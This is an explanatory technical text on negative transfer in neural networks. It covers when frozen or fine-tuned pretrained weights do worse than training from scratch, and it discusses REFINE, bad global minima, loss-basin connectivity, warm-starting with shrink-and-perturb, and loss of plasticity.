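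The U-Net's architecture differs from the encoders', so it is not a strict scratch baseline. It also received every available channel of each image, while some encoders did not receive the terrain data or needed the radar images converted to a format they could accept. The comparison with all the labels therefore favours the U-Net, but this advantage cannot explain why the frozen encoders overtook it when labels were scarce. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), which tests models on satellite images of infrastructure, found the same tendency. When the training data was cut to 30%, linear heads on frozen encoders kept more of their performance than a supervised baseline did.

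Whether a frozen encoder has the features a medical task needs can depend on the kind of image. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a frozen encoder trained only on natural images. It beat some encoders built for medicine on several tasks, but its features worked poorly for electron microscopy, PET scans (which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer) and microscope slides of tissue. Larger versions did not reliably do better, so a bigger model trained on the same kind of photographs may still lack the features a task needs.

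An encoder that does poorly when frozen can still be a good starting point for fine-tuning. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), the best linear classifier on frozen features detected kidney abnormalities with an AUC of 0.605, where guessing would give 0.5. Fine-tuning the same encoder raised the AUC to 0.840. The frozen features may have contained some of the information in a form that a linear classifier could not use. The classifier also received an average over each feature map, which could have obscured the signal from a small lesion.

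### Freezing at different depths

An engineer can also freeze only the first few layers and retrain the rest. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested this at every depth of an eight-layer image classifier. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained one network on each half. They copied the first layers of the A network, froze them, added randomly initialized layers on top and trained those on B. The baseline, a network trained from scratch on B, was 62.5% accurate.

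Freezing the first one or two layers, which contain generic edge and colour detectors, barely lowered accuracy. Freezing more layers lowered it more, and a control experiment showed that missing features were only part of the reason.

In the control, the frozen layers came from the B network itself, so they had every feature that B's categories required. Accuracy still dropped when the researchers froze the first three to six layers, with the largest drops at four and five. The original upper layers, which the researchers had discarded, worked well with these frozen layers, but training from random weights did not find an equally good set. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone. This optimisation failure was possible because the retrained part contained several nonlinear layers, so its loss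 was not convex. Some of these runs may have ended in poor local minima, but accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish that from very slow training.

With seven layers frozen, only the output layer was left to train, which is a convex problem, and the control almost matched the baseline. The transferred network's drop in accuracy was therefore due mainly to its features. The drop was 8 percentage points for the random split and 25 for a harder split, which put man-made objects in one half and natural things in the other. Even so, frozen layers from the dissimilar half worked better than frozen random layers, which left the network close to guessing when three or more layers were frozen.

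Both drops are negative transfer in the strict sense. They are unsurprising because the target dataset has hundreds of thousands of images, enough for a network to learn its own features. When Yosinski and colleagues also trained the copied layers on the random split, the drop disappeared. The fine-tuned networks beat the scratch baseline by an average of 1.6 points, or 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. Control networks trained for just as long on B alone did not improve in the same way, so extra training time did not cause the gain.

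### Adding a small trainable encoder

Another remedy keeps the base model frozen and adds a second encoder to supply the missing features. In *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025) describe a method called REFINE, which gives the same input to the frozen encoder and a second, usually small, encoder. It joins their features and passes them to a linear head. Training on the target data changes only the second encoder and the head.

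In the linear model above, the second encoder could learn the part of t perpendicular to s. If the frozen features are already good, the second encoder has little left to learn. If they are useless, the head can give them zero weight and rely on the second encoder, which is then an ordinary network trained from scratch.

Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of this combination. Take the best linear head on the frozen features and subtract its output from the true target function. What is left is the remainder that the second encoder has to learn. Let r measure how large and how rapidly varying this remainder is, k how smooth it is, d the number of inputs, p the number of frozen features and n the number of target examples. If the size of the second encoder suits r, the error above the unavoidable label noise is at most of the order of

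r^(2d/(2k+d)) · n^(−2k/(2k+d)) + p/n

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. When the frozen features explain almost everything, r is close to zero and only p/n remains, the cost of fitting a linear head. When they explain nothing, the first term shrinks with n at the best rate that any method trained from scratch can guarantee for functions of that smoothness. In the worst case over a class of such functions, REFINE's error therefore shrinks at least as fast as that of the better of two alternatives, training from scratch or putting a linear head on the frozen features.

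The proof assumes that the labels come from a smooth function plus random noise, the loss is squared error, the second encoder has a suitable size, and training finds the global minimum of the training loss. The last assumption is strong because the second encoder has hidden layers and its loss is not convex, so the theorem does not cover runs that stop short of the global minimum. The bound also leaves out constant factors, so REFINE can still perform worse than training from scratch on a particular dataset.

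It sometimes did in the experiments. The table gives percent accuracy on new data from the target task. The scratch network is small and has a different architecture from the base model. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, STL contains similar photographs at a higher resolution, and USPS and MNIST contain handwritten digits. In the last two rows, the task is to judge whether a product review is positive.

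| Source → target | Scratch | Linear head on frozen encoder | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 56.6 | 38.9 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 48.7 | 50.3 | 53.4 |
| Clipart → sketches | 18.9 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| USPS → MNIST | 62.1 | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| Book reviews → kitchen reviews | 71.7 | 66.7 | 72.7 |
| DVD reviews → electronics reviews | 68.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |

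The linear head did worse than the scratch network on five of the seven pairs. REFINE beat the scratch network on six, though some of those margins are no larger than the variation between runs. On the first pair, it recovered most of the 18 points that freezing lost but finished 2.2 points behind. It also lost by 1.3 points in a test with small transformers on CIFAR-100, where the researchers had deliberately mixed up the source labels of similar categories. The method makes negative transfer much smaller and rarer, but the paper's title claims more than that.

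REFINE's advantage was clearest when the base model was very bad. Xu and colleagues pretrained a network on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels randomly changed, then used it to classify CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. A linear head on the frozen features was 19.5% accurate. REFINE and the network trained from scratch both reached 56.6%, so REFINE's second encoder had made up for the nearly worthless features.

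They also tested whether a more powerful head would be enough by replacing the linear head for the electronics reviews with a small nonlinear network and enlarging it by up to 500 times. Accuracy stayed at 65% to 66%, below the scratch network's 68.5%. This is consistent with the frozen features lacking something the task needed, although the larger heads could also have overfitted, since there were only 400 labelled reviews. Adding more frozen encoders did not solve the problem either. With half the labels corrupted, a classifier on the combined features of eight base models reached 48.2%, compared with 49.3% for training from scratch and 52.5% for REFINE.

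The extra encoder sometimes adds many weights to train. REFINE had about 5% as many trainable weights as the frozen model for the CIFAR networks, but 97% as many for the reviews. The researchers also used one learning rate and 30 epochs of target training throughout, so a network trained from scratch might have done better with its own settings.

The clearest example of a model with missing features is scGPT. It was pretrained on the gene activity of individual cells separated from their tissue, so it never received information about where each cell was. Xu and colleagues used it to identify which region of a human lymph node each cell came from, a task that depends heavily on position. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cells and false alarms and runs from 0 to 1.

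With 1,000 labelled cells, heads trained on scGPT's frozen features scored between 0.24 and 0.29. A simple network trained from scratch that used the cells' positions scored about 0.47. REFINE combined the frozen features with a small encoder for positions and scored about 0.52, or above 0.70 with 3,000 labelled cells. The heads on scGPT lacked the positions that the other two methods used, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well scGPT represents gene activity. Fine-tuning all of scGPT's weights would not have supplied the positions either, because the model has no input for them.

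## How the starting weights decide which minimum fine-tuning reaches

Fine-tuning can change an encoder's features, whereas freezing preserves them, so a fine-tuned network can learn features that the pretrained model lacked. When a large fine-tuned network still does worse than its scratch baseline, it has more likely reached a solution that fits every training example but generalises poorly than become trapped in a local minimum with high training loss. Such trapping is a common explanation for negative transfer, and it does happen, most easily in very small networks.

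### A unit that cannot start learning

A network with one hidden unit and two weights is enough to produce a real trap:

f(x) = a·max(0, wx)

Suppose the source task is to learn y = −x from the inputs −1 and −2. The weights a = 1 and w = −1 do this perfectly. The target task is to learn y = 2x from the inputs 1 and 2, so the correct outputs are 2 and 4. With the source weights, wx is negative for both inputs, so the unit outputs 0 and so does the network. The mean squared error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10.

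Training needs a slope for each weight:

∂L/∂a = average of 2(f − y)·max(0, wx)

∂L/∂w = average of 2(f − y)·a·x, counting only inputs for which wx > 0

While the unit is inactive, both are zero and gradient descent doesn't change the weights. Small changes to a or w don't activate the unit, so the loss is 10 everywhere nearby. The point meets the definition of a local minimum, although it lies on a plateau.

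Fine-tuning avoids this problem when both weights start positive. With a = 1 and w = 1, the outputs are 1 and 2, the loss is 2.5 and both slopes are −5. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves both weights to 1.25 and cuts the loss to 0.48. The second step cuts the loss to 0.015, and the weights settle at about 1.41, where aw = 2 and the loss is zero.

The usual training aids cannot activate the silent unit. Raising the learning rate has no effect because the slope is zero, and neither does momentum, because the earlier slopes were also zero. Weight decay shrinks w towards zero but never changes its sign.

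Random initialisation can cause the same failure, because a random w is negative half the time. The failure becomes rare as networks grow. With ten randomly initialised units, the chance that all of them output zero on positive inputs is 1 in 1,024. A wide network pretrained on negative inputs also still responds to positive ones, because units with a positive w receive no gradient during pretraining and, without weight decay, keep their random values.

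*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that larger networks have traps of this kind too. For any two-class dataset that a flat boundary can separate, a network with one layer of ReLU units has a local minimum with a loss above one half. At the minimum used in the proof, every unit outputs zero on the same examples, which make up at least half the dataset. The network already classifies the remaining examples by a wide enough margin that they contribute no gradient. Training does not necessarily end in such a trap, however. In one example from the paper, a small enough network very probably gets stuck, while a large enough one very probably reaches a global minimum.

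### A perfect fit that generalises badly

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, deliberately gave a ResNet18 network bad starting weights. They made several copies of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero and gave every copy a random label. They trained the network until it had memorised these labels. Because copies of the same image often had different labels, the network had to rely on accidental details to tell them apart. The researchers then trained it on the original images with the correct labels.

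With plain gradient descent on small batches, the pretrained network and a network trained from random weights both reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images, the pretrained network was 56.0% accurate and the scratch network 84.8%, a transfer gain of −28.8 points. This gap was not visible in the training curves, because both networks fit the training images at about the same speed. The pretrained network had reached what the researchers call a bad global minimum, where the training loss is as low as it can be but accuracy on new images is poor.

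They measured how far the weights had moved:

relative distance = |w_start − w_end| / |w_end|

The distance was 0.95 from random weights but only 0.21 from the random-label weights. Small corrections were enough to fit the correct labels, so most of what the network had used for memorising stayed in place. In a toy version with two well-separated clusters of points, a network that memorised random labels and then learned the correct ones divided the clusters with a needlessly convoluted boundary that ran close to some of the points. A network trained from scratch drew a simple boundary midway between the clusters.

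Training aids changed the outcome completely. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18 on new images, in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training aids | Random start | Random-label start | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 56.0 | −28.8 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 | −4.2 |
| Augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 | −4.0 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 | −0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 | −0.5 |
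| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |

Momentum alone nearly closed the gap, probably in part by making the steps longer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a very large learning rate for a few iterations might also let plain gradient descent escape, and they used standard schedules to separate the two effects.

Weight decay works more gradually. At the strength of 0.0005 and learning rate of 0.1 that the researchers used, each step shrinks a weight by 0.005%. The first 150 epochs contain about 58,600 steps, which would reduce a weight that receives no gradient to about 5% of its starting value. The distances they measured are consistent with heavy shrinkage. With all three aids, the final weights' relative distance from the random-label weights was 12.4, which is possible only if the starting weights were at least 11 times as large overall as the final ones.

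The experiment shows that starting weights can decide which global minimum a network reaches, and that training accuracy can be perfect even when the network generalises worse. It does not show that ordinary pretraining has this effect. A network trained on correctly labelled photographs learns real regularities, while this one had only noise to learn. The harm also grew with the number of randomly labelled copies, so its size partly reflects how many the researchers chose to use. A more realistic case is a network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it. This network can also generalise worse than one trained from scratch, even though every label is correct.

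The last row of the table also does not guarantee that standard training aids will protect an ordinary fine-tuning run. Liu and colleagues trained for 350 epochs and began with a high learning rate, whereas fine-tuning is often much shorter and uses a lower rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, 5,000 steps with the same weight decay would shrink an unused weight by only 0.25%. Fine-tuning might therefore fail to remove a fault that their full recipe erased, although they did not test this.

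### What fine-tuning keeps from the source task

Pretraining can bias which perfect fit fine-tuning reaches, even without any random labels. A one-layer network with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why. Suppose the correct weights for the target task are (0.8, 0.6) and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the label 0.8. The slope for w₂ is multiplied by x₂, which is zero, so training changes w₁ but leaves w₂ at its starting value.

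A network that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.8, 0). Its error, the squared distance from the correct weights, is 0.36. A network that starts from the source weights (0.6, 0.8) ends at (0.8, 0.8), with an error of 0.04, because the inherited w₂ happens to be nearly right. One that starts from (0.6, −0.8) ends at (0.8, −0.8), with an error of 1.96. All three networks fit the training example perfectly.

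The same happens in the deep linear model, where a network trained on source weights s has to learn target weights t at an angle θ to them. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, so that γ = n/d is below 1, some directions receive no gradient. They hold on average a share 1 − γ of the target's squared length. In these directions a network trained from scratch stays near zero, and its error is (1 − γ)|t|², or simply 1 − γ, since t has length 1. A fine-tuned network still has the source weights there, and its error is (1 − γ)|t − s|², which equals (1 − γ)(2 − 2cos θ). The difference between the two gives a theorem that Tahir and colleagues proved for large n and d:

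fine-tuned error = scratch error + (1 − γ)(1 − 2cos θ) if γ < 1

fine-tuned error = scratch error if γ > 1

The extra term is zero at 60°. For directions the data do not cover, the source weights are a better guess than zero at smaller angles and a worse one at larger angles. The table uses γ = 0.5 and label noise σ = 0.2, and includes the frozen encoder's large-sample error for comparison.

| θ | Scratch error | Frozen error | Fine-tuned error | Transfer gain from fine-tuning |
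|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.04 | +0.50 |
| 30° | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.17 | +0.37 |
| 60° | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 75° | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.78 | −0.24 |
| 90° | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.04 | −0.50 |

At 75°, the added error is 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.259), or about 0.24. Fine-tuning still beats freezing at that angle, so an engineer who compared only those two methods would choose fine-tuning and miss that training from scratch does better. At 90°, fine-tuning does slightly worse than freezing, because a head on the frozen encoder can give the useless feature a weight of zero, while fine-tuning leaves half of it in the network.

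Once there are more examples than dimensions, the training data cover every direction, so only one set of overall weights has the lowest loss. Fine-tuning and training from scratch then both reach those weights. Enough target data therefore removes the harm from fine-tuning, but the harm from freezing remains however much data is added.

The amount of target data changes the size of the gain or loss but not the angle at which one becomes the other. Noise in the source data does change that angle. If there are more source examples than dimensions, with γₛ examples per dimension and label noise σₛ, the gain is zero at

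cos θ = ½(1 + σₛ²/(γₛ − 1))

With two source examples per dimension and source label noise of σₛ = 0.5, fine-tuning helps only when the angle between the source and target tasks is below about 51°. A base model trained on noisy labels has to be closer to the target task than one trained on clean labels for fine-tuning to help, because fine-tuning keeps some of the noise along with the useful weights.

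Gradient descent reaches the lowest possible training loss from either start, so none of this depends on local minima. Tahir and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations of linear networks, but their experiments with ReLU units tested only frozen features. The 60° boundary is a property of the linear model and shouldn't be read as a threshold for real networks. The mechanism is more general. Where the target data don't determine a network's behaviour, the network may keep behaving as it did on the source task.

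### Why a pretrained start usually makes training easier

Experiments on image networks usually find that fine-tuning is fast and steady, which suggests that pretrained weights don't often trap gradient descent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, plotted the loss surface of ResNet50 around its starting weights. The surface was much smoother around weights pretrained on ImageNet than around random weights. They also measured how much the loss changed along the gradient at each training step, and found far smaller swings in the pretrained network. On a smooth surface, the slope at the start of a step remains a reliable guide throughout the step.

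They traced part of the difference to the size of the gradients. Backpropagation calculates gradients by working backwards from the output, multiplying by each layer's weights in turn. In the randomly initialised network, the gradient grew as it passed through the layers, while in the pretrained network it stayed about the same size. The pretrained weight matrices were small in the directions where the gradient was largest, which kept it from growing.

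Pretrained weights can help with optimisation even when their features are not useful. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the target images into blocks and shuffled them, shrinking the blocks down to single pixels. Shuffled pixels contain no edges or shapes, so pretrained features that detect these are useless. As the blocks shrank, training from random weights slowed drastically, but fine-tuning stayed about as fast. On photographs and clip art, fine-tuning's advantage in final accuracy shrank with the blocks, as expected if that advantage comes mainly from reused features.

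Fine-tuning a pretrained network also tends to reach a flatter minimum than training from scratch. Liu, Long and colleagues found that the loss curved less steeply around the final weights of fine-tuned networks, which researchers often associate with better generalisation. Their paper attributes this to pretraining on a large dataset, which leaves the weights in a wide, flat region, and to fine-tuning on a similar task, which moves them too little to leave it. A less similar task requires larger changes, which may move the weights out of the region.

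Their measurements only partly support the second half of this account. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on several datasets and recorded how far its weights moved, summed over layers and scaled by the number of images.

| Target task | Distance moved | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 101 kinds of common object | 1.22 | 4.6 |
| 200 kinds of bird | 2.38 | 21.0 |
| Models of car | 3.70 | 14.0 |

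The common objects are the most like ImageNet, and learning them required the smallest change. The car network moved further than the bird network but made fewer errors. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so a higher error does not show that moving further caused harm. Training error was close to zero on all three tasks, so any harm would have been to how well the networks generalised, not to how well they fit the training data.

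### Networks that share a basin

Fine-tuned networks that stay near the same pretrained weights could still end up in separate valleys. To find out, researchers mix the weights of two trained networks, A and B:

w(m) = (1 − m)·w_A + m·w_B

They test the mixed network as m goes from 0 to 1. If the loss rises in between, there is a barrier, and the two networks lie in different basins. In the one-weight example with minima at 0.96 and −1.04, the loss averages 0.39 at the two minima and is 1.38 halfway between them. The test is informative only along a straight path, because curved paths of low loss appear to connect almost any two solutions of a large network.

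Neyshabur and colleagues applied this test to chest X-rays, photographs and drawings, and found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights. Some mixtures were slightly more accurate than either network. Two networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier between them, even when they started from identical random weights and differed only in the randomness of training.

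The fine-tuned networks were also closer together in weight space. On photographs, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 193, compared with 815 between two networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the gap was much smaller, with distances of 200 for the fine-tuned pair and 255 for the scratch pair. Pairs of fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes. The pictures that only the fine-tuned network got wrong were usually ambiguous, while those that only the scratch network got wrong included many easy ones. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has a stronger prior, which is harder to adapt to the target task.

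Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how strongly the starting weights determine which basin training reaches. They copied a network, changed the copy slightly and trained both on the same examples in the same order. At the very beginning of training from random weights, changing a single weight was enough to send the copy to a different basin. Changes made after only 0.5% of training produced much smaller barriers between the two trained networks. Pretrained networks could withstand changes orders of magnitude larger.

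That stability depended on the tasks. ResNet50 was more stable moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than the reverse. More pretraining made the image networks more stable, but this did not always hold for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five language tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining led to the largest barriers. The language model OLMo also became less stable with longer pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

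Fine-tuning one base model can lead to several basins. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found this in three language tasks and linked the basins to different ways of generalising. Many of the fine-tuned models performed well on text like their training data, but special test sets revealed that some ignored word order. Models with similar results on these test sets usually had no loss barrier between them, while models that generalised differently usually did. Some runs learned a different rule that also fitted the data, became trapped in their basins, and grew more disconnected from the other models as training continued.

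### How a basin can both help and confine

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, describe the choice of starting weights as a form of regularisation, because it makes some solutions much more likely than others. Let rₖ be the chance that a random start lies in basin k and πₖ the chance that a pretrained start does. If eₖ is the average test error of the networks that finish in that basin, then

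transfer gain = Σ (rₖ − πₖ)eₖ

Suppose there are two basins, one with a test error of 10% and the other with 20%, and random starts land in each equally often. The average error from training from scratch is then 15%. If pretraining always leads to the first basin, the gain is +5 points, and if it always leads to the second, the gain is −5. Both basins may contain perfect fits to the training data. Pretraining makes the results more consistent in either case, so agreement among fine-tuned networks isn't evidence that they reached the better basin.

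Erhan and colleagues showed that this restriction can help. They pretrained networks on handwritten digits without labels, one layer at a time, and then fine-tuned them to recognise the digits. Among networks with two hidden layers, the average test error was 1.37% for pretrained networks and 1.77% for randomly initialised ones. Drawing new random weights with the same spread of values as the pretrained ones gave 1.69%, so the benefit came mostly from the particular combination of weights rather than their size.

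Better optimisation does not explain the benefit either. At the same training loss, the pretrained networks had a lower loss on new digits than networks trained from scratch. In one experiment, the researchers limited the last hidden layer to 20 units to keep it from memorising the answers, and trained for longer than usual. The pretrained networks fitted the training digits less well than the others but still generalised better.

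The restriction is hard to undo. Erhan and colleagues compared 50 pretrained networks with 50 scratch networks by plotting their answers on the test digits throughout training. The two groups began in different regions and stayed there, and the pretrained group covered a much smaller area. Even after 7.5 million updates, the first layer of a pretrained network detected nearly the same patterns as before. The researchers' explanation, which resembles Pratt's, is that pretraining enlarges the weights, making the units respond more abruptly and the loss surface more rugged, so gradient descent cannot travel far. They call the end of a run an "apparent local minimum" because there may still have been a narrow downhill path that training could not find.

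The same restriction harmed small networks. Pretraining raised the test error when the hidden layers had few units and lowered it when they had many. Erhan and colleagues suggest that a small layer can hold only a few features, and the ones that best describe the images in general may not include those that distinguish the digits. A small network also has little freedom to begin with, so restricting it further does more harm.

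A network can stay in the basin where it starts even when it is given more data. In the linear model, the starting weights stop mattering once there are more examples than dimensions, because only one solution remains. A network with hidden layers can have separate basins even with unlimited data. When Erhan and colleagues trained on a stream of 10 million distorted digits, the advantage of pretraining did not fade. The stream included the examples used for pretraining, so the networks trained from scratch had seen just as many images. The starting weights had a lasting benefit here, but badly chosen ones could do lasting harm in the same way. The effect does not always last. In the COCO experiments of He, Girshick and Dollár, the detector trained from scratch caught up with the pretrained one after longer training.

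Once a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and does little to move the network to a better basin. Augmentation and weight decay can still move it, as they did for the network pretrained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10. A barrier between a fine-tuned network and a more accurate one trained from scratch does not prove that the fine-tuned network was trapped, because barriers also exist between equally good networks trained from scratch.

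## How much of the pretrained weights to keep

Fine-tuning tends to leave a network close to its starting weights, which can help or hurt. Engineers can influence how much the network changes by shrinking the weights before training, choosing the learning rate, penalising certain features or training the head before the encoder. They may need to do this even when the source and target tasks are identical.

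### Training on half a dataset, then on all of it

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of an image collection until the networks fitted it, then continued training on the whole collection. They compared this warm start, which begins from weights learned earlier, with training the same networks on the whole collection from random weights. The table gives percent accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images. SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches, and Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

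| Network and optimiser | Random start | Warm start | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 | −4.5 |
| ResNet18, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 | −3.6 |
| Three-layer network, SGD | 39.0 | 37.4 | −1.6 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 | −3.3 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5 | 39.6 | −0.9 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8 | 33.3 | −0.5 |

The warm-started ResNets fitted their training images as well as the others, so this is a failure to generalise. Warm-starting barely hurt logistic regression, which has a single linear layer and a convex loss, so the starting point has little influence on where training ends. The drop in accuracy also depended on the images. With Adam, ResNet18 lost 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.1 on photographs of house numbers.

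Training for a few epochs on the first half of the images was enough to cause damage, and the gap was larger when the first round used a smaller share of the images. When the researchers added images 1,000 at a time and retrained after each addition, the warm-started network fell further behind as the collection grew.

One possible cause of the poor generalisation is an imbalance in gradient size between old and new images. After the first round, the network already gives the right answers for the old images with high confidence, so they produce almost no gradient, while the new images produce large gradients and dominate the early updates. Ash and Adams measured the gradients from the two halves separately and found a drastic difference in size, which a network starting from random weights doesn't have. The measurement alone does not prove that the imbalance caused the poor generalisation.

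They also looked for ordinary training settings that would remove the gap, trying every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in both rounds. Some warm-started networks matched the ones trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, even without counting the first round. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so these settings closed the gap by erasing most of what the networks had learned in the first round.

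### Shrink and perturb

The remedy that Ash and Adams proposed keeps more of the earlier learning. Before the second round, it replaces every weight w with

λw + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 with no noise this is an ordinary warm start, and at λ = 0 only the noise is left. The noise comes from a newly initialised network, scaled down, because different layers need different amounts.

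A one-layer network with two inputs shows the effect. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−score) that the answer is "yes". Suppose the first round of training ended with weights (4, −2). An old example has input (1, 0), a new one has input (0, 1), and the correct answer to both is "yes". The gradient from each example has size 1 − p.

| | Weights | p, old example | p, new example | Gradient, old | Gradient, new |
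|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | (4, −2) | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.881 |
| After shrinking with λ = 0.3 | (1.2, −0.6) | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.231 | 0.646 |
| After adding noise (0.02, −0.01) | (1.22, −0.61) | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.648 |

Before shrinking, the new example's gradient is 49 times as large as the old one's, and afterwards it is less than three times as large. The network still gives the same two answers, one right and one wrong, but with less confidence.

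Shrinking has a stronger effect in deeper networks. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the final scores by λ^L. With λ = 0.6 and three layers, the scores fall to 22% of their old size, but their order doesn't change, so the network gives the same answer. Normalisation layers cancel much of the rescaling, and a ResNet kept its accuracy under all but extreme shrinking.

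In the experiment with deliveries of 1,000 images, λ = 0.6 and a noise scale of 0.01 matched the accuracy of training from scratch in much less time. Smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than training from scratch and were still faster. Shrinking only the last layer did not close the accuracy gap with training from scratch. Adding noise without shrinking helped, but enough noise to bring accuracy to 54.4% raised the training time to 165 minutes. Training from scratch reached 55.2% in 34 minutes, and an ordinary warm start reached 50.8% in 14 minutes.

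Ash and Adams also tested the method on transfer between datasets, training ResNet18 on one dataset and then on varying amounts of another. An ordinary warm start often did better than training from scratch when target data were scarce, but often did worse when there were more. For some dissimilar pairs, training from scratch was better at every size. Shrinking the weights with λ = 0.3 and adding very little noise did at least as well as the better of the two, so an engineer using this method would not need to predict how much target data makes training from scratch the better choice. However, the experiments used no data augmentation, so the result may not hold when it is used.

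The same idea can help when a small language model supplies the starting weights for a larger one. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), the researchers placed the weights of a 32-million-weight model inside a 286-million-weight model, shrank them and added noise. The best shrink factors were usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Adding noise gave a substantially lower loss than setting the new weights to zero.

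### Why regularisation closed one gap and not the other

Liu and colleagues pretrained networks on random labels and found that weight decay, augmentation and momentum together completely undid the damage. Ash and Adams tried weight decay and two other forms of regularisation, and none of them closed the warm-start gap. These results seem hard to reconcile, because random labels ought to be the worse start.

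The two results differ less than they appear to, because weight decay alone did not close the gap in either study. It left Liu and colleagues' pretrained network 4.2 points behind, and the four strengths that Ash and Adams tried left gaps of 4.1 to 8.8 points. Liu and colleagues brought the gap below one point with any two of their three aids combined. Ash and Adams did not use augmentation in any of their experiments.

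Liu and colleagues also used a much higher learning rate, starting at 0.1, while Ash and Adams held theirs at 0.001 in their regularisation tests. At 0.001, the same weight decay shrinks the weights 100 times more slowly. This slower decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the strongest penalty Ash and Adams tried shrank the weights about twice as fast as Liu's did, and the gap was still 8.8 points, though results varied widely between runs. With a high learning rate, the gradient steps can also move the weights further.

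The studies also judged success differently. Liu and colleagues considered only final accuracy, while Ash and Adams also wanted to save time and rejected settings that closed the gap without saving any.

Later tests suggest that shrink-and-perturb partly duplicates the usual training aids. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, trained more than 15,000 image classifiers, including many that they shrank and perturbed at intervals while the dataset stayed the same. Total training time was equal with and without the method. These are ResNet18's accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

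| Training aids | Standard training | Shrink-and-perturb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Augmentation and a falling learning rate | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| Augmentation, a falling learning rate and weight decay | 95.0 | 94.7 |

The benefit disappeared when all the aids were carefully tuned. Shrink-and-perturb still made the result less sensitive to the learning rate and weight decay, and it improved accuracy considerably when some of the training labels were wrong. These networks received no new data partway through training, so the experiment is better evidence about regularisation than about warm starts.

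*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the half-then-all test, with 100 epochs on each stage. With weight decay, the warm-started version outperformed the one trained from scratch in most of the small networks, which contradicts the earlier result. Weight decay gave no advantage in VGG-16, a much larger convolutional network. Shrink-and-perturb worked well in VGG-16 but only marginally in small networks. Which method works better may therefore depend on the architecture.

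Changing the learning rate is sometimes enough. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that repeatedly raising and lowering it reduced the damage from warm starts and from early training on corrupted images. This method worked less well when the early fault affected only some classes. Such a fault is also harder to notice, because overall accuracy changes less.

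### Loss of plasticity

The warm-start gap is one form of loss of plasticity. By the definition in *AltNet* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, a network has lost plasticity if training cannot improve it as effectively as a newly initialised one. Such a network may no longer fit new training data, or it may fit them but generalise worse, as the warm-started ResNets did. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) warns against tracing both problems to a single mechanism. A network cannot learn anything new if its weights hardly change, but it may still generalise badly when they change freely.

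Researchers have proposed several signs that a network is losing plasticity:

- **Silent units.** A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training example stops learning, like the one in the two-weight network. As more units fall silent, the network has less capacity left for the new task.
- **Low feature rank.** The rank of a set of features is the number of independent directions in which they vary. In the deep linear model, pretraining reduced it to one.
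- **Weight growth.** Larger weights make each update matter less, as Pratt observed in 1992.
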